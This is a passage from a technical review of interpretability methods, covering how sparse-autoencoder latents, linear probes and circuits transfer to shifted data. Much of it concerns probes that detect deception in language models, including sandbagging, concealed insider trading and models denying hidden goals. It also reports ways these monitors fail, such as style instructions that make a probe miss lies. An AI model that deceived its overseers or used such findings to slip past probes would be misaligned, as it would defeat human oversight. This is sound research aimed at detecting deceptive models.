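This method needs a frozen dictionary because latents in a newly trained one might have no counterparts in the old one. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs for one part of Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their latents when only their random starting values differed. Comparing two separately trained dictionaries could therefore suggest that the model had changed a lot when it hadn't.

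A frozen dictionary cannot have a separate latent for a concept that first appears during fine-tuning. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studies crosscoders, which learn one shared dictionary from the base and fine-tuned models and can therefore represent new concepts as well as old ones that have changed. Because a crosscoder has to be fitted to the fine-tuned model, its results on that model do not come from a frozen test.

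## Do sparse features transfer better than plain linear probes?

On the evidence so far, probes built on a few SAE latents don't transfer better than dense probes, which put a weight on every entry of the activation vector. In language models, the SAE probes often transfer worse. This surprised some of the researchers who ran the comparisons, because there is a sensible argument for the opposite.

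### The argument from sparsity

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented both the argument and results that count against it. They distinguish three things a probe can learn. Noise is a pattern in the training examples that is absent from fresh examples from the same source. A spurious correlation holds across the source distribution but not on the target, while the true signal holds on both. With enough data, any reasonable probe avoids fitting noise, but two probes with equal held-out scores can still differ in how much they rely on spurious correlations.

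A dense probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights, so it can combine many weak cues, such as punctuation or typical phrasing. A probe limited to a few latents is much less able to do this. If those latents represent concepts such as danger and violence, the probe should pick up mostly the true signal.

That conclusion depends on four premises:

- The property is a simple function of a few concepts that the model represents.
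- The dictionary has a latent, or a small group of latents, for each of those concepts.
- Choosing latents by their source scores finds these ones, rather than latents for accidental features of the source data.
- The chosen latents respond to the same concepts on the target.

Using only a few latents is also the main reason a sparse probe might have an advantage. Before thresholding, a latent's value is a · h + c, where a holds the latent's encoder weights and c is an offset. A weighted sum of these values is also linear in h, so a dense probe could have learned the same rule. But the threshold sets small values to zero, which lets a sparse probe draw boundaries that no linear probe can.

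In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that such boundaries matter when a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, they estimate that a method exploiting sparsity needs about 920 dimensions, while a linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical activation vector has 4,096 dimensions. These estimates are rough because the formulas behind them leave out constant factors.

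A linear probe can fail on new combinations of concepts. Suppose activations have two entries, and three concepts have the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The source contains only A with B, at (0.5, 0.87), and B with C, at (−1, 0). The linear probe for A with the widest margin puts its boundary halfway between those two points. On the target, A appears with C, at (0.5, −0.87), which lies exactly on that boundary, so the probe does not classify it either way. A plus C is the only way to build this point from positive amounts of at most two of the directions, so a sparse code correctly identifies A if the dictionary contains the right directions.

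### Can source data pick out the right latents?

Heindrich and colleagues tested this with their single-latent probes for unanswerable questions. They chose the latents by five-fold cross-validation on SQuAD, using each latent's value at the last token. They then tested the probes on the yes/no questions, the equations, the celebrity questions and IDK, a set of 484 SQuAD-style examples.

At layer 31, the best latents were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD, compared with about 90% for the dense probe. Neither was consistently better on the target datasets. A few of the top latents matched the dense probe on IDK and did well on the celebrity questions, where the dense probe did badly. Several latents and the dense probe did well on the equations, but the latents did badly on the yes/no questions. Scores at layer 20 were generally lower.

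The dictionary had latents with over 80% accuracy for every dataset, so it was not the obstacle. As noted earlier, the search on SQuAD missed several of these latents. A latent's rank on SQuAD also poorly predicted its rank on other datasets. Combining several latents raised the SQuAD score but did not beat the best single latent on the target datasets.

Transfer also depended on the choice of source, and could become considerably worse when the researchers searched on the yes/no questions instead. Each unanswerable example in that dataset pairs a passage with a question taken from a similar example, so the dataset covers only one way for a question to be unanswerable.

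These results don't favour dense probes either. The dense probe's target scores depended strongly on which random sample of SQuAD was used to train it, even though probes from different samples pointed in similar directions. The study's main results use latent values from before the threshold is applied. By the formula above, each of these single-latent probes is a linear probe whose direction comes from the dictionary, so the study mostly compares how well different directions transfer. Using values from after the threshold left fewer useful latents but did not change the overall pattern of results.

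While preparing their data on harmful prompts, Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. The latent was therefore useless for detecting harm, even though it was easy to interpret.

A common way of choosing latents can easily favor ones that predict the label only in the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues rank each latent by its average value on positive examples minus its average on negative ones, and Smith and colleagues used the same ranking as one of their two methods. Suppose a latent for danger has the value 3 on 80% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones, and is zero otherwise. Its averages are 2.4 and 0.3, a difference of 2.1. A question-mark latent with the value 6 on half the harmless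 prompts and zero elsewhere has a difference of 3, so it ranks higher. If questions are equally common among harmful and harmless prompts in the target data, that latent carries no information about harmfulness there.

### Does the dictionary contain the concept?

Smith and colleagues ran their main experiment on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes for harmful intent on 4,046 examples, held out another 1,014, and scored the frozen probes on 3,850 shifted examples from different datasets. They put some prompts inside jailbreaks and others inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in a harmful-looking text. Some kinds of jailbreak and harmless task appeared only in the shifted set.

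The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the held-out examples and 0.999 on the shifted ones. A single latent could not fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and did well on the held-out examples, but did distinctly worse on the shifted set. Five latents closed most of the gap to the dense probe, though a small gap generally remained. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap.

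The dense probe scored 0.999, so sparse probes could at best match it. The test also covered only one pooled target, but it does show that sparse probes can do worse than dense ones under conditions the DeepMind researchers had expected to favour sparsity.

To see whether the SAE itself was losing information, they trained dense probes on its reconstructions instead of the original activations. These probes could use everything the SAE preserved, so a poor choice of latents cannot explain their losses. The table shows how far they fell below the ordinary dense probe:

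| Loss from using reconstructions | Training | Held-out | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| SAE fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

For the original SAE, the loss on shifted data was about 27 times the loss on held-out data, so a held-out test would have given almost no warning of it. The SAE probably discards information that matters more on the shifted prompts. Alternatively, the information may survive, but the weights fitted on source reconstructions miss it. A reference fitted on target reconstructions would distinguish these explanations.

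Training the SAE on more suitable text helped only up to a point. Training it from scratch on chat data worked about as well as fine-tuning it on chat data, and adding the probe's prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

The concept may also be too complicated for a few latents to capture. Smith and colleagues suggest that "harmful intent", as their datasets define it, may not be a simple combination of basic concepts and may depend on the values of the people who labelled the data. They add that the dense probe's success would then be surprising. Kantamneni and colleagues found that sparse probes performed better on held-out tests across 113 datasets as they used more latents, which suggests that single latents often capture only part of a property.

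Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, work out when a few latents can be enough to separate a concept. In a basic SAE, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so one latent can separate a concept only if a flat boundary can put all the concept's examples on one side and everything else on the other. If non-examples surround the concept, several latents can still isolate it by all being active at once, as long as no non-example lies between the concept's examples. In two dimensions, this takes at least three latents, because two straight lines cannot enclose anything. A single-latent probe may therefore fail because of the concept's shape rather than because the SAE was badly trained.

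Artificial data avoid this ambiguity because researchers build the activations from known concepts. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses such data, dense probes recovered the 4,096 most frequent concepts with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. This comparison involved no distribution shift, so the SAE's latents matched the true concepts imperfectly even on familiar data.

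Barin-Pacela and colleagues traced a similar failure to the dictionary's directions. They tested SAEs on new combinations of familiar concepts, as in the two-dimensional example, then replaced the one-step encoder with a search for the best code for each input. This search did not close the gap when it used the SAE's dictionary, but it recovered the concepts almost perfectly when it used the true dictionary. Sparse codes can therefore handle this kind of shift in principle, but current SAEs do not learn good enough directions to do it.

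### Do latents keep their meaning on new data?

A latent may match a concept well on the source data only because that data contains just one form of the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found this when they tested Gemma 2 9B on eight shifted datasets. Three were translations into another language, three changed how names were written or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two were harder versions of standard tests of grammar and logical entailment. They trained the probes on up to 1,024 unshifted examples and scored them on 300 shifted examples per dataset.

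They ranked latents by the difference in averages described above and fitted a penalised logistic regression to the top ones. Dense logistic regression often transferred better. With 300 examples, half positive, the margin of error on an AUROC near 0.8 is about 0.05, so small differences on a single dataset mean little and larger failures are more informative.

One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent that seemed to represent living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on French. It was more active on the English phrase than on any of its translations into 15 languages, and it did not activate on the French one at all. Its label was reasonable for English text, but the latent responded to something closer to the English words than to the idea of a living room. Accidental correlations were a smaller part of the problem, since dropping latents that looked irrelevant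 recovered little of the lost performance.

Zhang and colleagues' framework explains why a perfect score on the source data doesn't rule this out. A latent that separates a concept from everything else in the tested data can still behave differently on other data. It may activate across large regions where the source has no examples and the target may have many.

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) had GPT-2 small complete sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on 2,000 such prompts and picked ten latents that each responded strongly when one particular name was the answer. On the source data, each of the ten detected its name with an AUROC of 1.00.

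The AUROC stayed at 1.00 when Munigety used new places and objects, and again when he reworded the sentence. But in a test that averaged over five latents, false alarms rose from 1% to 3% with the new places and objects and to 4% with the reworded sentence. Since the ranking was still perfect, a higher cut-off would have removed these false alarms.

The latents' effect on the model was less stable. On the original prompts, removing a latent lowered the model's preference for the name it detects by an average of 0.89 logits. After the rewording, the average effect was 0.42, even though the latents still activated strongly. For the name Sid, the effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08. A latent that still detects its name well can therefore stop being a good way to change the model's output.

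New names caused a different problem. For eight names that weren't in the SAE's training prompts, none of the ten latents was ever the most active. The most active latent was instead one of three others, each of which responded to several names. One was the most active for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. The SAE had learned these more general latents, but the search for latents specific to each training name didn't find them.

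The test was also easier than the perfect scores suggest, because the negative prompts did not contain the name at all. A latent that detected the name anywhere in the sentence could have scored just as well. Munigety did not compare the latents with a dense probe, so the study can't show which transfers better.

### Where have sparse features done better?

Some of the best results for SAEs come from image models. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained linear classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on four shifted versions of it. Some classifiers used a model's ordinary activations and others used SAE latents. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from using the latents:

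| Image model | Held-out photos | New photos | Sketches | Unusually hard photos | Artistic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.2 | +3.6 | −8.8 |
| CLIP | +2.2 | +2.4 | +0.3 | −2.5 | −1.8 |
| ResNet | −1.9 | −2.2 | −3.4 | −2.4 | −4.1 |

Olson and colleagues conclude that SAEs do better than the original activations on shifted data, but this is true in only 5 of the 12 shifted comparisons, and the largest change is a loss. They suggest that ResNet did worse because it was trained only on ImageNet, and they note that more tuning might have raised the scores of the ordinary classifiers. Their classifiers also use all the latents, so the gains are not evidence for choosing a few.

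The best-known positive result in language models is Anthropic's 2024 work on classifiers for prompts about biological weapons. According to Heindrich and colleagues, Anthropic found that SAE features could transfer well to other languages in some settings, though a mismatch in text format could hurt their performance. The failure on "living room" shows that transfer across languages depends on which latent is used. Heindrich and colleagues also say the weapons task depends mostly on vocabulary, which may make it easier than recognising an unanswerable question.

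The Anthropic classifiers slightly outperformed their baselines, but Kantamneni and colleagues suggest this may be because the single dataset tested happened to suit SAEs, or because the baselines were weak. The Anthropic researchers took each latent's highest value across all tokens in the prompt, which makes sense if a latent stands for a concept. They did the same with each entry of the ordinary activation vector, even though a single entry rarely means anything on its own.

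Kantamneni and colleagues built a dense probe that learns which tokens to weight most. On 60 datasets, SAE probes that used the highest feature values beat last-token dense probes 19.6% of the time. Adding the new dense probe to the comparison reduced this to 8.7%. The drop explains part of the SAE probes' original advantage, but the tests used held-out data, so they don't settle how the methods compare under distribution shift.

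Sparse probes did have an advantage on data with wrong labels. One latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, but it often disagreed with the labels of CoLA, a standard grammar dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the original labels. They then trained probes on the original labels and tested them on sentences whose labels appeared to be wrong. The single latent did best, followed by a probe on 128 latents, and logistic regression did considerably worse. This evidence supports a version of the argument for sparsity, that a probe with very few fitted parameters has less capacity to learn the labellers' mistakes.

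Latents also help find flaws in a dataset before anyone freezes a probe. In a dataset of human and AI writing, Kantamneni and colleagues found a punctuation latent with an AUROC of 0.82. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. They could find the same flaw by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and looking at the highest-scoring tokens, but latents are more convenient because many public ones are already labelled. Smith and colleagues removed the question-mark cue and other formatting differences before their main experiment. This also helped the dense probe, so part of its near-perfect transfer may be due to the SAE.

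Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to treating the DeepMind results as a test of SAEs. He thinks sparse probes might not transfer much better than dense ones even if an SAE separated a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand. He doubts the premise that classifiers transfer better when they depend on only a few concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs, because it implies they failed to find the right concepts for a task people care about.

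Marks thinks a fairer test would have a person decide which latents the probe may use, based on what the latents appear to mean. He and his colleagues had used this approach to remove gender-related latents from a classifier that predicted professions from biographies, without needing gender labels. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on the same task, so the task was an easier test than it had seemed. A stronger test would use a cue that nobody can delete from the text, and the person would choose the latents before seeing any target data.

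## Why do frozen probes fail on new data?

A frozen probe fails when several rules fit the source data equally well and the probe has learned one that doesn't work on the target data. Experiments on deception and truth probes, the best-tested case, suggest three causes: properties that always coincide in the source data, source data with too little variety, and directions that help on the source data but hurt on the target data.

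Much of this work builds on Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), who trained a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* describes the design. The researchers took simple facts and inserted each one as the model's reply under two system prompts, one asking the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. They ignored the end of each reply, so the remaining words could still begin either a true or a false statement. Since these words were identical under both prompts, the probe had to rely on activation differences caused by the instruction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues interpret these differences as the model's intention to deceive.

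The probe transferred well to more realistic deception, such as hiding insider trading. Jayabahu reports an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on such data, though the probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses.

### Does the result hold on smaller models?

In October 2026, Bajwa and Poesio used the same kind of training pairs on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They compared five probes, which differed in how they found the direction and how they combined tokens. On held-out facts, three had an AUROC of 1.000 and the others had 0.996 and 0.948. On two shifted datasets, pooled, the best AUROC was 0.722.

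The best probe scored 0.992 on the small AI Liar dataset, while the best score on the much larger Roleplaying dataset was 0.706, from a different probe. The pooled AUROC of 0.722 mostly reflects performance on Roleplaying, the harder dataset, because about 87% of the positive-negative pairs used to compute it come from within Roleplaying and fewer than 1% from within AI Liar.

Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the difference could come from how each dataset defines deception. In AI Liar, as in the training pairs, the honest and deceptive versions of a scenario contain the same answer, and only the system prompt makes it a lie. In Roleplaying, the two versions share the system prompt and the question, so deception depends on the content of the answer.

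A probe that responded only to the system prompt would separate the training pairs perfectly. On Roleplaying, it would give both versions of every scenario the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5. The best probe scored 0.706, so it also responded to something in the answers, but not enough to detect the lies reliably.

This explanation can't be complete, because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the same kind of training pairs and their probe had an AUROC of 0.964 on Roleplaying. Bajwa and Poesio think model size is a plausible reason for the gap, but they tested only one model.

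*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* also repeats the recipe, on Gemma 2 9B. Its probe averaged 0.689 across ten deception datasets, with scores from 0.374 (MASK known facts) to 0.984. Reference probes fitted to the target datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained nearly all the information needed.

### Properties that coincide in the source data

A probe with no information about the truth would have an AUROC of about 0.5. An AUROC of 0.374 is much lower, which means that the probe tracks something related to the truth but ranks the examples backwards. The low score doesn't show that the model has hidden the truth or no longer represents it.

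Jayabahu showed in September 2026 how this can happen, using the game in which a model should tell an ally a secret bit truthfully and tell a rival the opposite:

| Speaker | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher fits a "truth probe" on ally conversations only. The true bit and the prescribed answer are the same in all of these conversations, so the labels cannot determine which one the probe should track. Jayabahu calls this **perfect aliasing**. If the model never makes a mistake, the answer it actually gives matches the labels too.

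If the probe's score equals the prescribed answer, its AUROC on ally conversations is 1. On rival conversations, the score is 0 when the true bit is 1 and 1 when the true bit is 0. Every pair of examples with different true bits is then in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0 for truth and 1 for the prescribed answer. For any probe, the two AUROCs on rival conversations add up to 1 because one label is the reverse of the other.

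Jayabahu tested this on Gemma 2 9B after training it with rewards to play the game. In this version, each conversation assigned random letters to 0 and 1, so a probe could not succeed by tracking the output letter. The model lied in every rival conversation. At the final layer, probes fitted on ally conversations and then frozen averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations over three training runs. Probes fitted on a mixture of ally and rival conversations scored 1.000.

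Only the 0.006 score comes from testing a frozen probe under shift. The 1.000 is a held-out score on the source distribution, because the mixed probes were fitted on data that included rival conversations. Those probes also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers of examples. The experiment shows that the final layer still contained the true bit, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

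Coinciding labels can lead to a reversed probe, but they don't always. Two other reward-trained models had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and probes fitted to their ally conversations scored 0.815 and 0.969. Reversal also depends on the layer. Where the final-layer probe was reversed, probes from earlier layers often ranked the rival conversations perfectly.

The system prompt states the secret bit, so the mixed probe might only be detecting a copy of it. Jayabahu therefore made a version of the task in which the model has to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Mixed probes on Gemma stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against copying. A mixed probe fitted on two wordings of this task and then frozen scored 0.93 to 0.98 on two other wordings from layer 28 onwards. This does test a frozen probe on new wordings,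 but all four wordings require the same comparison.

Mixed training also requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which a developer may not have if nobody has caught the model lying. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing caused the failures other researchers have reported.

In one MASK example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answers a question about known software problems in the 737 MAX. The default probe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* flagged this answer as deceptive. The paper hypothesizes that the probe treats an honest answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. In ordinary training data, the situation usually calls for the truth, so a probe may not learn to distinguish being honest from doing what the situation calls for.

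*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* separates these two properties. Its main probes are trained on true and false statements that follow the request "Please tell me a fact", so a true statement is also what the user expects. In another dataset, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, and a true statement counts as the lie because it goes against the request. A probe that tracked only literal truth would score 0 here, and one that tracked only the user's expectation would score 1. The probes scored about 0.55, so they may have tracked a mixture of the two, or neither very well.

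### Source data with too little variety

A probe can also learn a stylistic feature of the source data that happens to correlate with the label. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, a May 2026 preprint by Sachin Kumar, tests this on the Gemma 3 models. Kumar trained probes on answers to factual questions, using system prompts to request either honest or deliberately false answers. He then added an instruction to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's.

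On the 27B model, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.993 on plain text to an average of 0.485 across the styles, compared with an average of 0.759 on the 4B model. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which removes the surface cues the probe relied on.

Kumar then trained new probes on the plain data plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four. Their average AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. He concludes that the collapse was entirely due to narrow training data.

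That conclusion is too strong, because the 27B model's scores of 0.485 and 0.983 come from different layers:

| 27B probe | Layer | Average AUROC on the four unseen styles |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain data | 27 | 0.485 |
| Trained on plain data | 34 | 0.921 |
| Trained on plain data and four other styles | 34 | 0.983 |

At layer 34, the extra styles raised the score by 0.062. Kumar attributes the difference between the two plain-data probes to the change of layer, which would account for most of the recovery. He chose layer 34 during the experiment with styled training data, so someone with only plain data might not have chosen it.

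It is also unclear whether the improved probe detects deception. In 29 to 41% of the examples labelled "deceptive", the model gave the correct answer despite being instructed to lie. The original 27B probe scored 0.998 on these examples and 1.000 on those where the model lied. It therefore seems to detect the instruction to deceive, whether or not the model follows it. This could help users notice that a model has been told to deceive, but it cannot show whether a particular answer is false.

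Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the two labels agree. If d_H and d_D are the rates at which the model lies under honest and deceptive instructions, and both instructions are equally common, the agreement is

½ [(1 − d_H) + d_D].

If a training set has equal numbers of honest and deceptive instructions, and the model never lies under the honest instruction but lies 65% of the time under the deceptive one, then whether the model was told to lie matches whether it lied in 82.5% of examples. A probe could therefore fit most of the data by detecting either the instruction or the lie. The remaining examples don't help it learn to detect lying if their labels record the instruction.

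More variety in the training data helps only if it covers what changes in the target data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trained 2,000 probes while varying the honest and deceptive prompts, the facts, the tokens and the layer. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of facts explained 2.5%. The pattern was similar on Llama-3.3-70B. This is also consistent with the results in *Rift*, where every prompt followed one template and transfer between subjects was perfect.

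Training a probe with prompts written for a specific kind of deception can raise its score. On MASK known facts, a probe trained with prompts about lying under pressure scored 0.697, compared with 0.374 for the default. Choosing the best of these specialised probes for each dataset raised the average over the ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.797, but the choice used the target labels, so 0.797 is not a frozen result. Choosing one probe for all ten datasets, using small samples from three of them, gave an average of only 0.721.

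The researchers also tested the specialised probes on 16 artificial datasets, each built around one known kind of deception. They matched probes to datasets by category name, without using target scores, and the matching probe beat the default on 12 of the 16. A user who knows what kind of deception to expect may therefore benefit from a specialised probe, at least on artificial data.

### Directions that help on the source and hurt on the target

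Even when the source data contain a direction that transfers, the best source probe may give more weight to one that doesn't. Suppose a probe combines two independent directions. Deceptive examples average +1 and honest ones −1 along the first direction, on both source and target. The second direction is a surface cue, where deceptive examples average +2 and honest ones −2 on the source, but −1 and +1 on the target. Values along each direction have a standard deviation of 1 within each class.

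The linear probe that best separates the source classes gives the cue twice the weight of the other direction. Its AUROCs are:

| Probe | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Both directions | 0.999 | 0.26 |
| First direction only | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Removing the cue makes the probe worse on the source data and much better on the target data. A researcher who compared the two probes on held-out source data would therefore choose the one that does worse on the target data.

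Yoo and Skapars looked for such directions in Llama-3.1-8B in September 2026. They started with the top 100 principal components of their role-play data, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. They selected components one at a time, each time adding the one that most improved AUROC on the target data when the probe's weights were fitted on source data. They chose the components using four fifths of the target data and scored the result on the remaining fifth.

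Sets of 8 to 15 components worked much better than the full activations on the two harder targets. One target was sandbagging, and the other was a dataset in which a model acting as a trader decides whether to report its use of inside information.

| How the directions were chosen | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging | Frozen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 | Yes |
| By interpretation of source examples | 0.881 | 0.662 | Yes |
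| By AUROC on target examples | 0.929 | 0.832 | No |
| Target-fitted reference | Over 0.93 | 0.869 | No |

The search shows that a probe with weights fitted to source data can do nearly as well as one trained on target data, but the search itself requires target labels.

Obvious rules for finding the right components did not work. When Yoo and Skapars kept the components with the largest weights in the source probe, transfer was about as poor as before. Keeping those with the largest weights in a target probe gave an AUROC below 0.5 on sandbagging. This could happen if a component separates the classes in both datasets but in opposite directions, as the surface cue does in the example above.

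Choosing components by interpreting them worked better. For each component, Yoo and Skapars showed GPT-5-mini the source examples that scored highest and lowest on it. They asked the model to describe the contrast, then rate from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They ran this twice and kept the 19 components rated 6, the highest rating observed, both times. A probe on these components closed 78% of the gap between the full-activation probe and the target-guided search on the insider-trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging.

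These two results count as frozen because the judge was given only source examples and the layer was not tuned on these targets. The layer came from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, which tuned it on true and false statements.

The judge's ratings look sensible but imperfect. It gave a 6 to a component that contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details. It gave only a 3 to one that contrasted language about illness and leave with language about projects, though the target-guided search selected that component for both harder targets. The remaining 81 components transferred worse than the selected 19 on all three targets, so the judge identified something useful. But the source has only 231 examples after removing ambiguous ones, and the gain of 0.056 on sandbagging is small. The method needs testing on other models and source data before anyone relies on it.

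### Is there a shared direction to find?

If each kind of deception has its own unrelated direction, no source probe will work on all of them. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) supports this view with truth probes from several question-answering tasks. The directions of most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and probes transferred only when their directions were aligned.

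*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* argues that poor transfer between two datasets doesn't rule out a shared direction, because training on one dataset may fail to find it. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, including those where probes trained on ordinary statements failed. A single jointly trained direction classified 85 to 100% of examples correctly, depending on the dataset. The test examples were held out, but every kind of deception in them also appeared in the training data. The paper warns that a new kind could evade even a broadly trained probe.

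Ordinary cosine similarity can also make two probes look more different than they are in practice. It gives every direction equal importance, although activations may hardly vary along most of them. The paper uses Mahalanobis cosine similarity instead:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)).

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the target activations. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data.

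For example, suppose the two entries of an activation vector are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 1. Probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Their Mahalanobis similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83. The probes would rank most examples similarly, because nearly all the variation is in the first entry.

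Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. This is less surprising given that the measure can be seen as a correlation between the source probe's scores and those of a probe trained on the target dataset. A source probe works on the target when the two sets of scores are similar. Calculating the measure requires the target-trained probe, and therefore target labels, so it helps explain a failure but can't predict one before those labels are available.

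Fine-tuning may make a model represent some kinds of deception more differently from ordinary falsehoods. The paper tests sycophantic lying by asking a model a science question, then asking again after a supposed expert has endorsed a different answer. If the model switches to the expert's answer, the response counts as a lie. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on these lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the fine-tuned chat versions. Each version had its own probe, so the drop doesn't show that a frozen probe fails after fine-tuning.

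Some frozen probes do transfer between kinds of falsehood. In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), probes trained only on "contextual" falsehoods also detected "introspective" ones, such as a model's denial of its own hidden goal. On one test of introspective falsehoods, all four types of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. Across eight models trained to have hidden goals, one type of probe had a median AUROC of 0.908. A simpler score based on the model's own report of whether it had been truthful reached 0.913, so the probe offered no clear advantage there.

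## Do circuits and steering vectors hold on prompts they were not found on?

Circuits and steering vectors often carry over to new prompts, but a good score on the source prompts doesn't show which ones will. A probe only reads activations, but a circuit or steering vector comes with a claim about the effect of changing them. A frozen test of either therefore has to intervene in the model on target prompts and measure that effect.

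### Scoring a circuit

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) contains the most detailed test of circuits. It treats a model as a graph whose nodes are MLPs and attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention) and whose edges are the direct paths between them. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, and the larger models in the study have about a million. To find a circuit, the researchers estimate how much each edge contributes to the right answer on each prompt, average over the prompts, and keep the top 5% of edges.

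They score the circuit by leaving its edges intact and replacing what every other edge carries with its value on a counterfactual prompt. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The counterfactual prompt replaces the second "John" with a random name, so it no longer indicates who receives the drink. Let m be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. **Circuit faithfulness** is

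f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where G is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with nothing intact. The ablation scores for dictionaries remove the important parts, while this one keeps them and removes the rest.

Suppose m is 5 for the full model, 1 with nothing intact and 4 with only the circuit intact, so m(C) = 4. The faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.75. If some of the omitted edges normally push the model away from the right answer, removing them could raise m(C) to 6, giving a score of 1.25. This is no better than 0.75, since both are 0.25 away from the full model's score of 1. If m(C) were 0, the score would be −0.25, which means the circuit does worse than no circuit.

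The score is also unstable when the full model barely differs from the empty one. In the example, changing m(C) by 1 changes the score by 0.25, but if m(G) were 1.2, the same change would change the score by 5. Rai and colleagues had to drop one comparison for this reason.

### A test on 136 pairs of prompt types

The study covers four tasks, each in several variants:

| Task | Example | Answer | Variants |
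|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | 7 |
| Entity binding | A list of objects and the boxes they are in, followed by "Box D contains the" | The object in box D | 17 |
| Addition | 10 + 50 = | 60 | 5 |
| Sequence completion | A repeated list of names, cut off before the last one | The missing name | 3 |

The variants keep the task but change its complexity, wording or the things it mentions. One IOI variant has three people instead of two, and another calls them "Person X" and "Person Y". For each of the 32 variants, the researchers used 600 prompts to find a circuit and 200 others to score it. They ran the tests on GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model could not do well enough. They compared only variants that differ in one respect, which left 136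 pairs.

For a circuit C_i found on variant i and scored on variant j, they calculate the shortfall

Δ = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j),

where D_j is the set of test prompts for variant j and C_j is the circuit found on variant j, which serves as the target-fitted reference. If the carried-over circuit scores 0.7 and the reference scores 0.9, the shortfall is 0.2. Both circuits face the same prompts, so a variant on which every circuit scores badly doesn't count as a failure of transfer.

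A small shortfall could be due to the choice of test prompts. To estimate this noise, the researchers drew two random resamples of a variant's test prompts, scored that variant's own circuit on both, and repeated this 2,000 times. The variant's noise floor is the 95th percentile of the differences between the two scores, and the median floor was 0.056. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors.

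| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
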